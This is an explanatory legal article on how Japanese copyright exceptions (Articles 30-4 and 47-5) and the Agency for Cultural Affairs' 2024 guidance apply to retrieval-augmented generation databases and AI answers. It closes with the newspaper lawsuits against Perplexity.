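# How Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs applies copyright law to retrieval-augmented generation

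## RAG, the two copyright exceptions and the official guidance

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a generative AI model. The system finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question, and the model uses them to write an answer. AI search services, which search the web and reply in prose with links, often work this way, as do many office assistants that answer from a company's own files. The documents are often newspaper articles, books or reports under copyright, so operators need to know when they must ask the copyright owner's permission.

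How Japanese copyright law treats RAG depends mainly on two exceptions in the Copyright Act, which the Agency for Cultural Affairs (Bunkachō; "the Agency") administers. Article 30-4 is the broad exception that developers rely on to train AI models. Article 47-5 is a narrower exception for search and analysis services. In the *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan* (*AI と著作権に関する考え方について*, 2024), a subcommittee of the Council for Cultural Affairs (文化審議会) took the view that Article 30-4 does not cover copying for RAG where the aim is to output the source works' creative expression, the part of a work that copyright protects. Article 47-5 may still apply, but only to minor uses.

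### How RAG works

A language model on its own generates text from patterns it learned in training. It repeatedly computes the probability of the next word and does not normally paste together pieces of its training data. RAG adds outside material, which need not have been in the training data. A typical RAG system works in four steps.

1. The operator collects documents, either by crawling websites (visiting pages automatically and saving them) or by taking them from an existing archive.
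2. Software cuts the documents into passages and converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages close in meaning get similar numbers. The store of these lists is a vector database. The operator usually keeps the original wording beside the numbers, because the model needs words to work from.
3. When a user asks a question, the software converts the question into numbers in the same way, finds the passages nearest to it, and places their text in the model's input together with the question.
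4. The model writes an answer. The answer may report a fact from the passages, summarise them, or repeat their sentences.

Some services use an ordinary search engine instead of vectors. The lawyer Idei (出井, 2025) illustrates this simple version in *著作権法+αの視点で考える！*, a seminar for publishers. A user asks for tomorrow's weather in Tokyo, a search engine finds the forecast, and the model uses it to write a sentence giving the chance of sunshine, with a web address. Idei distinguishes this from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which changes how a model behaves by training it further on a small set of data. RAG changes only what goes into the model.

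The subcommittee lists five points where copying may occur before any answer appears. Four are in training, when data is gathered and when it is fed in, both for the basic model and for any further training. The fifth is building a RAG database, which covers steps 1 and 2 above. The subcommittee classes this as "development and training", although it doesn't require training a model.

The answer in step 4 falls under what the subcommittee calls the "generation and use" stage. If the model reproduces a work's creative expression, that is a new act of copying, and sending the answer to users over the internet may be a public transmission. Step 3 is not listed separately, but Tatsuhiro Ueno, a Waseda University law professor who sat on the subcommittee, points out in *'General Understanding' on AI and Copyright in Japan* that loading a work into a computer can count as copying under Japanese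 law, even inside a single company. Most of the legal argument, however, concerns the database and the answer.

### What copyright protects

The Japan Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection of AI-Generated Material and Recent Topics in Japan* translates the Copyright Act's definition of a work as a "creatively produced expression of thoughts or sentiments" in the literary, academic, artistic or musical domain. This definition excludes bare facts and data, stock phrasings that anyone would use, and ideas, theories and styles as such. The subcommittee says ideas are left free because owning them could conflict with freedom of expression and of scholarship, and because free ideas lead to a richer supply of works. A RAG answer that gives only the chance of sunshine takes a fact, which copyright does not protect, but copying a reporter's paragraph into the answer probably takes creative expression.

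Copyright also covers only the uses of a work that the Act lists. The two that matter most for RAG are reproduction (making a copy) and public transmission (sending a work to the public, including over the internet). Reading and remembering a work are not listed, so a person can read ten articles and report their facts without infringing copyright. A machine has to make copies to do the same job, so even a system whose answers contain only facts may need an exception for its database.

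The subcommittee judges the generated answer by the test that Japanese courts already use for human authors. An output infringes only if it is similar to an existing work and relies on that work. Similarity means that the essential features of the original's expression are directly perceptible in the output, and reliance means that the output does not match the work by chance. A copyright owner who proves infringement can obtain an injunction without showing fault, but damages require intent or negligence, and criminal penalties require intent.

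Besides Articles 30-4 and 47-5, the Act has exceptions for private copying, quotation and teaching, among others. An operator who meets the conditions of any one exception does not need permission.

Japanese law may apply to a service run from abroad. The subcommittee says this is more likely when, for example, the model runs on a server in Japan and produces output containing existing works, or when an internet service sends such output to users in Japan, wherever its servers are.

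### The 2018 amendment

Before 2018, Japan's copyright exceptions were mostly narrow and specific. A 2009 amendment added one for internet search engines and another for computerised data analysis, which Ueno describes as the first of its kind in the world. A new service just outside the wording of an exception could therefore infringe even if it did copyright owners no real harm. Industry wanted something more adaptable, and some called for a general clause like American fair use, under which a court weighs a set of factors to decide whether an unlicensed use is fair. The government took up the idea in its 2009 intellectual property programme, but the 2012 amendment added only further specific exceptions.

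The Council for Cultural Affairs returned to the question as the government looked for ways to encourage AI and big-data services, and in April 2017 its copyright subdivision opposed a fair use clause. The Agency's Copyright Division gives the reasons in its *Basic Approach* to the flexible exceptions (*デジタル化・ネットワーク化の進展に対応した柔軟な権利制限規定に関する基本的な考え方*, 2019). Most Japanese companies were anxious to obey the law and reluctant to litigate, so they cared more about clarity than flexibility. The public had a poor understanding of copyright, and a looser rule risked more careless infringement. Japan also lacks statutory damages, which let a court award a sum without proof of the actual loss. Copyright owners who sue there often spend more than they recover, and people who use works unfairly might take advantage of that. A fair use clause also raised constitutional concerns about the division of work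 between legislature and courts and the principle that the law must define crimes in advance.

Much of this was a forecast of how companies and courts would behave. It led the subdivision to recommend several exceptions of differing flexibility, which it sorted into three layers largely by how much harm a use may do to rightholders:

- The first layer holds uses that are not the normal way of exploiting a work and that ordinarily do its owner no harm. These get the most flexible rules. Article 30-4 belongs here.
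- The second layer holds uses that are also outside normal exploitation but may do the owner minor harm. The rules are still fairly flexible, though the law ties them to purposes of recognised social value. Article 47-5 belongs here.
- The third layer holds uses that public policy has reason to encourage, such as teaching. The legislature decides the scope of each exception separately.

The Diet passed the amendment on 18 May 2018, and the new exceptions took effect on 1 January 2019.

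Article 30-4 lets anyone use a work in any way, to the extent necessary, if the purpose is neither to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in it nor to let someone else enjoy them. Data analysis is one of the listed examples. The exception does not apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests.

Article 47-5 lets the operator of a computerised search or analysis service make minor use of works already available to the public when this is incidental to providing the results. Its second paragraph allows preparatory use, such as the copying needed to build a search database.

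The rationale for Article 30-4 is economic. Copyright owners earn money from people who want to read, watch or listen to a work, so a use that gives nobody that experience loses them no sales. Once the Agency accepted that premise, it had little reason to restrict such uses further, and the exception is unusually generous. Ueno notes that it does not limit who does the analysis or why, gives owners no right to opt out, and does not require lawful access to the work. He has therefore called Japan a "paradise" for machine learning, but he insists that the freedom covers training and not infringing outputs.

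An operator who loses the protection of Article 30-4 therefore loses a lot, though the Copyright Division had already noted in 2019 that a use with an enjoyment purpose may still qualify under Article 47-5. RAG is hard to classify under the two articles because turning documents into vectors looks like data analysis, but the operator does it to supply text for answers that people will read.

### Who wrote the guidance, and what weight it has

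The Agency's Copyright Division issued the Basic Approach on 24 October 2019 to explain Articles 30-4, 47-4 (on technical copying that accompanies using works on computers) and 47-5. It consists of questions and answers followed by a commentary on each article. Its examples for Article 47-5 include web search, book search and plagiarism detection. The division planned to update the document periodically and stated that it does not bind the courts.

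The General Understanding, dated 15 March 2024, comes from the Legal Subcommittee, an expert panel under the Council's copyright subdivision. Copyright concerns rights between private parties, so the Agency cannot set standards for it as a regulator would for an industry, and judges decide what the Act means in a particular dispute. But by 2023 artists, AI companies and users were all complaining of uncertainty, and there were hardly any judgments on generative AI, so the subcommittee offered an interpretation without waiting for the courts.

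The subcommittee met seven times between July 2023 and February 2024 and heard from all three groups. A public consultation drew 24,938 comments, 73 of them from organisations. Ueno recalls that members argued closely over the wording. A draft treated the frequent reproduction of training works in a model's output as possible evidence of the developer's purpose. Ueno objected that companies might feel forced to prevent any frequent reproduction, and the subcommittee changed the phrase to "remarkably frequently". Where members disagreed, the footnotes often record the competing opinion.

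The subcommittee states that the General Understanding gives its view at the time of publication, has no binding legal force, and makes no final legal assessment of any existing generative AI system or related technology. The text therefore does not determine whether a particular AI search service is lawful, and the subcommittee hopes that providers will explain the legal position of their own systems. According to SOFTIC, a Japanese foundation concerned with software and law, the Agency described the General Understanding as a refinement of the existing interpretation of the Act. On that description, the law itself did not change in March 2024, and a court can still interpret Articles 30-4 and 47-5 differently.

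A court may soon have the chance to do so. Major newspaper publishers have sued Perplexity, an American AI search company. The suits were pending in September, when the law firm Abe, Ikubo & Katayama updated its chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). Until courts rule, the two official texts are the most detailed public guide to how the exceptions apply to RAG.

The subcommittee said it would review the General Understanding as needed in light of new court decisions, technical change and developments abroad. The public record up to December 2026 shows no sign of a revised version. The Cabinet Office's progress report of April 2026 (*「知的財産推進計画2025」の進捗状況*) lists only one later document from the Agency on AI and copyright, the *Checklist and Guidance* (*AIと著作権に関するチェックリスト＆ガイダンス*, 2024). The Agency published it on 31 July 2024 to turn the General Understanding into practical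 steps for developers, providers, users and rightholders.

The government's *Intellectual Property Promotion Plan 2026* (*知的財産推進計画２０２６*) of 12 June 2026 still cites the March 2024 text. The Agency's notice for the copyright subdivision's policy subcommittee on 9 November names piracy as the only specific subject. The June plan does commit the Agency, the Cabinet Office and the competition authority to resolving the related problem of how AI summary services should treat robots.txt, the file website owners use to ask automated visitors not to access certain pages.

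## Copying works into the search database

Section 5(1)(c) of the subcommittee's General Understanding covers copying documents to build a RAG database, among its rules for the development stage. The copying raises no copyright issue if the documents contain no copyrighted works. If they do, the exceptions available to the operator depend on what it wants the system to output.

### The enjoyment purpose

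Article 30-4 does not cover copying with an enjoyment purpose, and the Agency's Copyright Division used the Basic Approach to explain what "enjoy" means. It started from a dictionary definition of *kyōju* (享受), roughly "to take in and savour something good", and arrived at a test of whether the act is directed at satisfying someone's intellectual or emotional needs through reading, watching or listening to the work. Enjoyment under this test does not require pleasure. An accountant who reads a dry tax commentary for work still enjoys it in this sense, because the text satisfies an intellectual need.

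The division considers a company's stated aims together with how the company uses the work and how the use came about. It gives the example of an organiser who invites a large audience to a film and calls the event a test of technology for making more moving images. The screening still has an enjoyment purpose because the audience watches the film.

Copying often has several purposes at once. Article 30-4 applies only if none of them is enjoyment of the work, so the subcommittee concludes that even a secondary enjoyment purpose rules out the exception. For example, a RAG operator may convert documents into vectors for data analysis but also want users to read sentences from those documents in the answers. That second purpose is enjoyment, so Article 30-4 does not cover the copying.

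The enjoyment must concern the work that the operator copies. For example, the subcommittee distinguishes a developer's hope of enjoying a model's output from enjoyment of the works in the training data. By the same reasoning, a user's satisfaction with a well-written RAG answer is irrelevant unless the answer contains creative expression from a source.

The relevant purpose is the operator's when it made the copy, and the system's later answers can only be evidence of that purpose. If a system reproduces its sources very often, a court may infer that the operator intended this from the start. But the subcommittee would not draw that inference where users deliberately prompted the system for copies. It made these points mainly about training, though a footnote applies the general reasoning about evidence to its RAG example.

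### Which RAG databases Article 30-4 covers

Applying this test to RAG, the subcommittee says that Article 30-4 can apply when an operator copies works, unless the operator aims to output all or part of their creative expression in the answers.

Article 30-4 therefore does not exclude RAG as such, although short summaries can suggest that it does. A teaching note from AXIES, a Japanese association concerned with information technology in universities, lists RAG among the cases where the exception does not apply. The note limits this to systems meant to generate works similar to existing ones, but a hurried reader could easily miss that condition, and the note does not mention that the exception can cover other RAG systems.

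Suppose two companies copy the same newspaper archive into identical databases. The first can rely on Article 30-4 because its system tells users which articles mention a certain flood, when they appeared and how many houses the water damaged. The second cannot, because its system answers with the reporters' own paragraphs.

The Basic Approach supports the first company's position. In 2019 the Copyright Division had already classed copying whole books for a keyword search as non-enjoyment use, where the search returned their titles and authors but showed users none of the text. A RAG system that returns only the location of documents is very close to this. A system that also states facts in new wording goes a little further, but copyright does not protect facts.

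Many systems fall between these two cases because they summarise works. The subcommittee mentions summaries when describing RAG but gives no separate rule for them, so the ordinary test of similarity applies. A summary that reports an essay's conclusion probably takes only an idea, while one that keeps the essay's distinctive phrasing and imagery may take creative expression. Article 30-4 does not apply if the operator aims to output even "part" of that expression, so an operator who designs a system to quote can rarely rely on it.

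If the operator instructs the model to report only facts but it occasionally repeats a creative sentence by accident, the database copying may still qualify, but the answer containing that sentence may infringe copyright.

The operator might also build a facts-only database under Article 30-4 and add a quotation feature a year later. The copyright scholar Yoshiyuki Tamura (2025) discusses this kind of switch in *生成AIをめぐる著作権法の課題* ("Copyright law issues concerning generative AI"). Article 49 treats a person who uses such a copy for an enjoyment purpose as having made a new copy at that moment, so the operator then needs another exception for the new copy.

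### How the passage changed in drafting

The first half of the rule was in doubt until late in the process. An outline draft of December 2023 still listed, as a question for the subcommittee, whether Article 30-4 could apply to RAG at all or whether other provisions such as Article 47-5 should govern it. The outline also described the problem more broadly than the final text does. It referred to vector databases built to output all or part of the "data" in existing databases or on the web, which would include bare facts. The final text refers to outputting the creative expression of works contained in the data. This change matters a great deal for systems that report only facts.

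By the public consultation in early 2024, the subcommittee's draft contained both parts of the rule. The main text ruled out Article 30-4 for databases meant to output creative expression, and footnote 16 allowed it for other RAG databases. The Japan Association of New Economy (新経済連盟), a business federation, quoted the draft in its February 2024 comment.

The association asked for examples of technical measures that would show an operator had no aim of outputting creative expression, because companies feared that RAG might make their systems refer to other people's copyrighted data. In the final version, the subcommittee moved the permissive sentence into the main text, ahead of the restrictive one, but added no such examples to the RAG passage. The closest it comes is a footnote on training, which records an opinion that effective measures against infringing output may suggest a non-enjoyment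 purpose. An operator that filters out long verbatim passages can cite this opinion, but has no assurance that a filter is enough.

### Objections to the purpose test

Some lawyers disagree that a second purpose can make Article 30-4 inapplicable. Ueno reports that the scholar Yasuyuki Echi and the former judge Makiko Takabe consider data analysis always a non-enjoyment use, because the article names it as an example of one. On their reading, a RAG operator could copy works for analysis regardless of the answers it planned to generate, and copyright owners would have to object to those answers rather than to the copying.

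Ueno finds the subcommittee's position understandable because Article 47-5 also mentions data analysis and allows an operator, on certain conditions, to show small parts of the analysed works. If Article 30-4 already covered copying done to show those parts, the separate rule on preparation in Article 47-5 would serve little purpose. Tamura also accepts this argument, although he sympathises with Echi's wish to free developers from the stricter conditions of Article 47-5. He doubts the argument from the wording, because a law can list something as an example of a category and still require it to meet the category's definition.

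Tamura, however, would draw the line differently. He thinks a developer of a general-purpose model should keep the benefit of Article 30-4 even if users may get the model to reproduce a work, provided the developer has done nothing beyond what general training needs. He gives data analysis for RAG as an example of going beyond that. This appears to deny the benefit to all RAG, whereas the subcommittee distinguishes systems that output creative expression from those that do not. His reasoning makes sense for a system designed to repeat its sources, but it is harder to apply to one that returns only titles, since the Copyright Division approved copying for that purpose in 2019.

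He also criticises the subcommittee's use of frequent copying as evidence of purpose. The training data of a model trained on much of the web will include thousands of pictures of a famous character, so the model may reproduce the character often even if nobody planned it. Nobody can say in advance what frequency counts as "remarkably" often. The objection is weaker for RAG, where the operator chooses which passages to retrieve and can instruct the model whether to quote them.

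### Preparatory use under Article 47-5(2)

An operator that wants to show some of the works' creative expression can invoke Article 47-5. Its second paragraph lets those preparing a search or analysis service copy works, transmit them to the public, or distribute copies, as far as necessary to prepare for the minor exploitation that the first paragraph allows. The subcommittee expects that building a vector database can qualify.

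Preparatory use does not have to be minor. Tamura explains that the law allows the operator to copy whole works because copying at this stage has not yet caused the owner any real economic harm. A search service could hardly work otherwise, because the operator cannot know in advance which two lines of an article a user will need. The second paragraph also lacks the first paragraph's express bar on using works that the operator knows were put online unlawfully.

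The operator must also meet standards set by government order, and the copying must not unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests. The paragraph covers only works already offered or shown to the public, whereas Article 30-4 has no such condition. This could affect an office assistant that searches a confidential report whose copyright belongs to an outside consultant. The operator may be able to rely on Article 30-4 if the assistant extracts only figures from the report, but neither exception covers the copy in the database if the assistant quotes the report's prose.

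The most important limit is that preparatory copying must be for a use allowed by the first paragraph of Article 47-5. Suppose a news service copies whole articles to show two lines of each beside its answers. Article 30-4 does not apply, because the copying is intended to output creative expression. The database can still be lawful as preparatory use if showing the two lines is minor and incidental.

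Suppose the service plans to give users most of each article in the reporter's words. These answers exceed minor exploitation, and the subcommittee says that the operator will in principle need permission for them. It does not say what happens to the database, but the wording of the second paragraph suggests that the operator loses the exception there too, because building a database for such answers is not preparation for minor exploitation. Unless another exception applies, the operator would need permission for both acts of copying.

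A service with mixed output is harder to judge, for example one that shows most users short extracts but gives subscribers much longer ones. The operator could argue that it needed the full copies for the short extracts anyway, so only the long answers infringe. A copyright owner could reply that the operator also made those copies for a purpose the paragraph does not allow. The subcommittee's RAG passage does not address this. The operator's argument seems stronger if long extracts are rare failures than if they are a feature it sells.

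### The proviso on unreasonable harm

An operator without an enjoyment purpose must still satisfy the proviso at the end of Article 30-4, which excludes copying that would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests. Whether copying does so depends on the nature and purpose of the work and how the operator uses it. The subcommittee asks whether the copying conflicts with the owner's market for the work or obstructs a potential future market. For RAG, the proviso mainly matters for systems that output only facts or locations, because the others already fall outside Article 30-4.

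The accepted example is a database that its owner sells in a form ready for data analysis. Anyone who copies it for analysis without paying takes what the owner is selling. The subcommittee extends the example to data that customers download or obtain through an API, an interface that lets one program request data from another.

It then considers a website that displays articles for people to read and also sells access to an organised database of them through an API. A company might avoid the fee by copying the articles from the public pages. The proviso may apply if the copied material reproduces the database's creative expression, which under Japanese law lies in the selection or systematic arrangement of its contents. Ueno infers that, for the proviso to apply, the company must copy enough articles to reproduce the creative choice of subjects behind the database, which a few hundred scattered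 articles are unlikely to do.

A notice that forbids AI use does not trigger the proviso by itself, because copyright exceptions exist to allow uses without the owner's consent. But if a site blocks AI crawlers with a technical measure such as robots.txt, and its owner has previously made or licensed databases for analysis, one can infer that the owner plans to sell a database containing the site's data. A company that bypasses the block and collects the data in bulk may be damaging that future market. The subcommittee cites the *New York Times*, which blocks AI crawlers and separately offers a licence and an API for data mining. The block need not cover every AI crawler, since robots.txt offers no way to exclude all of them while admitting all other crawlers. The subcommittee wrote this passage about AI training, but the proviso applies to all copying under Article 30-4, including copying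 for a RAG database.

The footnotes show how much of this the members disputed:

- The subcommittee thought that the absence of a robots.txt block suggests that no database for analysis is on sale. Another opinion was that it shows only that the person copying was not negligent.
- One opinion was that an API offered with a data-mining licence does not necessarily supply a database made for analysis.
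- Some comments went further and denied that evading a block necessarily harms a future market, or that the proviso should apply even if it does.
- There was also an opinion that, for copying that was already lawful before 2018, the proviso should cover only databases made for analysis. The Diet had resolved that the amendment should not take away existing freedoms. The subcommittee itself left open whether other cases could qualify.
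- In the other direction, one opinion held that knowingly copying pirated works makes the proviso more likely to apply.

When the proviso applies, it protects the database but not the individual articles in it. Ueno pressed this point until the last meeting, and the subcommittee added the words "in relation to the database work". A newspaper that owns a creative database could therefore sue someone for copying it in bulk, but a freelance writer could not use the same argument for a single column. Ueno worries that the Agency's later *Checklist and Guidance* could mislead copyright owners, because it says they can prevent AI training on their works by selling a collection of them as a database.

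Tamura would change the test because, in his view, Article 30-4 exists so that people can process the mass of material on the internet without clearing rights one by one. He therefore rejects the paid API example, because a company would have to check whether each site's owner sold a licence somewhere. He accepts the robots.txt example but considers the evidence of a planned sale unnecessary. Crawlers can read a standard block automatically, so respecting it takes little effort, and he thinks ignoring it should be enough to trigger the proviso. He would apply the same rule to the harm conditions in Article 47-5, so a RAG operator who ignored robots.txt could not rely on preparatory use instead.

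## How much of a work an answer may show

An operator may keep whole articles in its database as preparatory use, but the first paragraph of Article 47-5 limits how much of those articles users may see. The operator needs that provision only when an answer contains creative expression from a source. To rely on it, the operator must run a listed kind of service, use only works already public, and show no more than the service needs. The use must also be incidental and minor, must not unreasonably harm the copyright owner, and must follow standards set by government order.

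In the Basic Approach, the Copyright Division defends the exception partly on practical grounds. Search and analysis improve as they draw on more works, and no operator could realistically negotiate a contract for every one. If each extract is small, the owner loses few sales and little licence income.

### Services and works that qualify

Article 47-5(1) contains a closed list of services. Item 1 covers using a computer to search for the title, author, web address or other details that identify or locate what the user wants. Item 2 covers using a computer to extract elements such as words, sounds or images from a large body of information and compare, classify or otherwise analyse them. In both cases the operator must also provide the results.

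Item 3 lets the government add other services by order. The Agency invited suggestions after the 2018 amendment. A panel of the Council for Cultural Affairs found that each suggested service either might already fit items 1 and 2, or failed or seriously risked failing the requirement of incidental use. By October 2019 the government had not added any services.

The subcommittee thinks RAG answers may come under item 1 (location search) or item 2 (information analysis). A service that finds web pages and links to them looks like location search. The model's work on the retrieved passages looks more like analysis, and Tamura cites Echi's view that information analysis includes feeding works into a trained model to get an output. The analysis need not involve many works, because the division accepts that a single song contains enough sound data to count. The exception can also cover an operator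 that performs only part of the service, for example by passing on results that another company computed. But it does not cover someone who merely lists a novelist's books with an extract from each, because that involves no search or analysis.

The work must already be public. Material on the internet meets this requirement even if someone uploaded it without authority. Material on paper or another physical medium meets it only if the owner, or someone with the owner's permission, published it. The exception therefore does not cover a manuscript that leaked only as photocopies. It may cover one that leaked online, but the operator may not show it knowing that the upload infringes copyright.

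The extract must also be necessary for the service's purpose. In a search service, it lets users check that they have found the right thing. The division accepts showing book covers and CD jackets for the same reason. In an analysis service, the extract usually lets users check that the result has a proper basis. A quotation in an AI answer could serve either purpose, but one included only because the reporter put the point well is harder to justify.

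Article 48 requires the operator to name the extract's source where this is customary, normally including the author's name if it appears on the work.

### What counts as minor

Whether a use is minor depends only on outward features of what users see. The Act lists the share of the work shown, the amount shown and the precision of the display, and allows other factors. The division gives as examples the percentage of a song's running time, the number of characters from a novel or pixels in a photograph, and the area a photograph takes up on a printed page.

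None of these has a numerical threshold, so the courts will have to decide each case. An excerpt can also be a large share of a work but a small amount of text, or the reverse. Quoting a whole haiku uses 100 per cent of the work but only a few characters, while a page of a long novel may be less than 1 per cent of the book and still run to several hundred characters.

Public benefit does not affect how much of a work a service may show. The division explains that the condition exists to keep the owner's loss small, and a worthy purpose does not reduce that loss. A service that reproduces articles about earthquake safety may therefore show no more of them than a service that reproduces celebrity gossip may show of its articles.

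In a conversation, a user can keep asking follow-up questions and receive a new extract each time, a problem that mostly doesn't arise with a list of search results. The official texts do not specify whether to judge the extracts separately or together. Judging them separately would let a service give the user a whole article in small pieces, so a court would probably want to add them up or treat the total as unreasonable harm.

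### Incidental use and the old search-engine exception

For a use to be incidental, the division requires that providing the result and showing part of a work be separate acts, with the first as the main act and the second as secondary. Its model is an ordinary web search, where the result is the web address, and a few lines of text (a snippet) or a reduced image (a thumbnail) help the user decide whether to open the page. If the result is the work itself, the two acts are no longer separate and the use is not incidental.

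This model comes from former Article 47-6, the 2009 search-engine exception that Article 47-5 replaced. The old article did not expressly require use to be incidental or minor. But the division says the services covered by that article met both conditions, because search engines usually showed only a few lines or a thumbnail and were meant to lead users to the original site. It concludes that whatever was lawful under the old article is still lawful.

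An AI search provider can claim the same purpose if its answers direct readers to the sources, but the claim is weaker if the answers are meant to make visiting those sources unnecessary.

### Is a generated answer a result or the work itself?

A search page shows the address and the snippet separately, but a generated answer can mix the model's conclusion with a source's sentences in one paragraph. It is then unclear whether the operator is providing a result accompanied by a work or simply providing the work.

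Ueno thinks that showing works in RAG answers can qualify if the use is incidental and minor. He compares RAG with two services already accepted as information analysis. A plagiarism checker reports how much of a paper someone copied and shows the matching passages. A medical service works out the best treatment from case reports and drug data and shows some of the material behind its recommendation. The medical service is quite similar to an AI answer, since both give a conclusion with evidence for it.

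Tamura also accepts that Article 47-5(1) can excuse generated output that is similar to a source and relies on it. The subcommittee said that the article may cover RAG answers, so it can hardly have thought that generating text always merges the result with the work.

The best support for the opposite view is in footnote 25 of the General Understanding, where the subcommittee discusses a system that generates a new picture containing the creative expression of an existing one. Providing the result and using the existing picture are then a single act, so the use is not incidental and the operator needs permission in principle. The subcommittee notes that this differs from RAG, but the reasoning applies easily to a paragraph in which a model has blended a columnist's sentences with its own.

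A publisher could add two arguments from the purpose of the exception. The provision's opening words describe the listed services as promoting the use of works by creating new knowledge or information, and an answer that replaces a publisher's article arguably does not promote the article's use. The division also says the exception is not for what it calls "content provision services", which take the form of search or analysis but show enough of a work to satisfy people's wish to read or watch it, at the expense of the original's market.

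The outcome probably depends on how the operator constructs the answer. One practical check is whether the answer would still offer a useful conclusion or a list of places to look without the borrowed words. If it would, those words were plausibly incidental, but if little would be left, the result was the work itself. When a user asks for the text of a columnist's latest piece, only the work itself can satisfy the request, so quoting it at length cannot be incidental, however the service lays out the page.

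### Unreasonable harm

Even a minor and incidental extract is unlawful if it unreasonably harms the copyright owner's interests. As under Article 30-4, the test is whether the use harms the work's market.

The division gives two examples of short extracts that may still be more than an answer is allowed to show. Someone who looks up a word often needs only one of its meanings, so a service that shows that meaning takes the place of the dictionary. Showing a film's climax may likewise satisfy people who would otherwise have watched the whole film. Each extract is a tiny part of the work but provides much of its value to the user.

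The same could be true of the punchline of a comic story. It is less obviously true of a news report, because much of what readers want from the opening paragraph is facts, which the service may state in its own words.

### Four answers drawn from one article

Suppose a newspaper publishes a 1,000-character article on why a town closed its hospital, and a user asks an AI search service for the reason.

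In one version, the service explains in its own words that the town could not recruit enough doctors, then quotes 40 characters from the article and links to it. The quotation is 4 per cent of the article, about as long as a snippet, and the explanation would be complete without it. This is probably lawful, provided the service also meets the government-order standards.

If the answer instead reproduces 600 characters, 60 per cent of the article, the use could hardly count as minor. The article's text also becomes the main thing the service provides, and the user has little reason to open the page. A link does not change this, so the operator would need permission.

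An operator that chose and retrieved the article cannot count on the separate exception for private use by arguing that the user generated the text. Tamura thinks the user is normally the person who produces an AI system's output, but not in special circumstances, among which he lists RAG.

An answer that restates only the facts in an article doesn't itself need an exception, even if it covers every fact. The newspaper may still lose readers. When the subcommittee discussed AI output that imitates only an artist's style, its main view was that lost demand is not the kind of harm Article 30-4 is concerned with unless the output shares creative expression. A number of members thought lost demand could count even without shared expression. If they are right, the newspaper might have an argument against the copying done to produce the answer, though not against the answer itself.

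The hardest case is a close summary, such as one of 150 characters that follows the reporter's argument and keeps her distinctive imagery. Article 47-5(1) allows use "in any way", which the division reads as including translation and adaptation, so rewording the text does not by itself exclude the operator. The operator must still show that the use is minor and incidental. The summary is 15 per cent of the article's length but condenses all of it, and there is no official guidance on how to measure the share. If the service offers only the summary, the use is hard to call incidental, because deleting the summary would leave no answer.

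A quotation can be minor without being incidental. If an answer consists entirely of 40-character quotations from ten articles, each quotation may be minor because it takes only a little from its article. But if the service adds no conclusion of its own and no links, it has provided nothing for the quotations to be incidental to.

### The standards set by government order

The Act gives the exception only to operators who follow the standards in Article 7-4 of the order that implements the Copyright Act and Articles 4-4 and 4-5 of the ministry's regulations. An operator that ignores these standards can lose the exception even if its extracts are short.

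Some of the standards apply to every search or analysis service:

- The operator must take measures against leaks from a database built as preparatory use. The division expects ordinary business precautions, such as a password or a computer kept off the internet. A leak that happens despite reasonable measures does not breach the standard.
- A business must check beforehand that its service meets the conditions of Article 47-5(1), for instance by reading the Agency's guidance or consulting an expert. The expert may be a member of its own legal department.
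- A business must also show a contact point for enquiries about the service. A general enquiry form is enough.

Two further rules apply to internet search. The operator may use material behind a password or similar barrier only with the consent of whoever set up the barrier. It must also leave out of its results any information that a site has forbidden others to collect for internet search, if the site did so in the customary way, through robots.txt or a tag in the page's code. Before 2019 the operator could not collect such information at all. Tamura explains that the present rule, which restricts only what the operator displays, suits people who gather pages by hand and filter them later, and does owners no additional harm.

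A company that builds a database for someone else's service has duties too. It must guard against leaks and, if the database is for internet search, help the service comply. It can help by leaving out blocked and password-protected pages, labelling them so the service can recognise them, or binding the service by contract.

AI search will often fall under the internet rules. The division defines an internet search service as one that searches for the web addresses of online information and provides the results, and says an analysis service that also supplies such addresses can be covered. A service that answers in prose and links to the pages it found fits this description. An office assistant that searches only a company's own files does not, but it must still meet the general standards if it relies on Article 47-5.

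The rules fit retrieval-augmented generation imperfectly because the drafters had lists of links in mind. The robots.txt rule applies only when a site blocks collection for internet search, so blocking only a crawler that gathers training data probably does not trigger it. It is also unclear whether a model may use a blocked page to write its answer if the page does not appear among the results.

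A service that gives no links may fall outside the internet rules. Tamura says that if a service does not provide internet search results, ignoring robots.txt becomes a question of unreasonable harm. An operator would gain little by removing its links to avoid these rules, because doing so would also remove the clearest evidence that the extracts are incidental, and it might breach the duty to name sources.

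## AI search services and the newspaper lawsuits

The newspaper groups that sued Perplexity in August 2025 object to it both storing their articles and sending text from them to users. Perplexity's service, which it calls an "answer engine", gathers current web pages on a user's question and summarises them, so the user often doesn't need to open the pages.

### The two suits

Three Yomiuri Shimbun companies sued Perplexity in the Tokyo District Court on 7 August 2025. According to Yomiuri's own report, republished in The Star as *Yomiuri sues US AI startup over use of articles*, the companies allege that Perplexity acquired 119,467 articles without permission between February and June 2025 and sent users answers with similar content. They claim that this infringed their rights of reproduction and public transmission, and they seek an injunction and about ¥2.17 billion in damages.

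Yomiuri priced each article at ¥16,500, using its regular licence fee as a guide, and the articles together come to about ¥1.97 billion. Published reports do not break down the rest of the claim, but it equals almost exactly 10 per cent of the ¥1.97 billion, the share Japanese plaintiffs customarily add for lawyers' fees. Yomiuri also says it has lost advertising income because Perplexity sends fewer readers to its site than ordinary search engines do.

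Nikkei and Asahi sued jointly on 26 August, seeking an injunction and ¥2.2 billion each. They allege that Perplexity has copied and stored their articles since at least June 2024, according to MLex's *Japan's Nikkei, Asahi newspapers sue Perplexity AI for copyright infringement* (2025). Yo Ota and Masaya Sasaki of the law firm Nishimura & Asahi use public statements to compare this suit with Yomiuri's in *読売新聞・日経新聞・朝日新聞によるパープレキシティ提訴* (2025). Nikkei and Asahi invoke the right of adaptation as well as the two rights Yomiuri relies on. They also say that Perplexity ignored their robots.txt files, and that its answers used articles Nikkei reserves for paying subscribers and articles Asahi had supplied to partners.

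The newspapers' remaining claim is that Perplexity named them and their articles as sources for answers that differed from the articles or were false. They say this damaged their reputation and broke the Unfair Competition Prevention Act.

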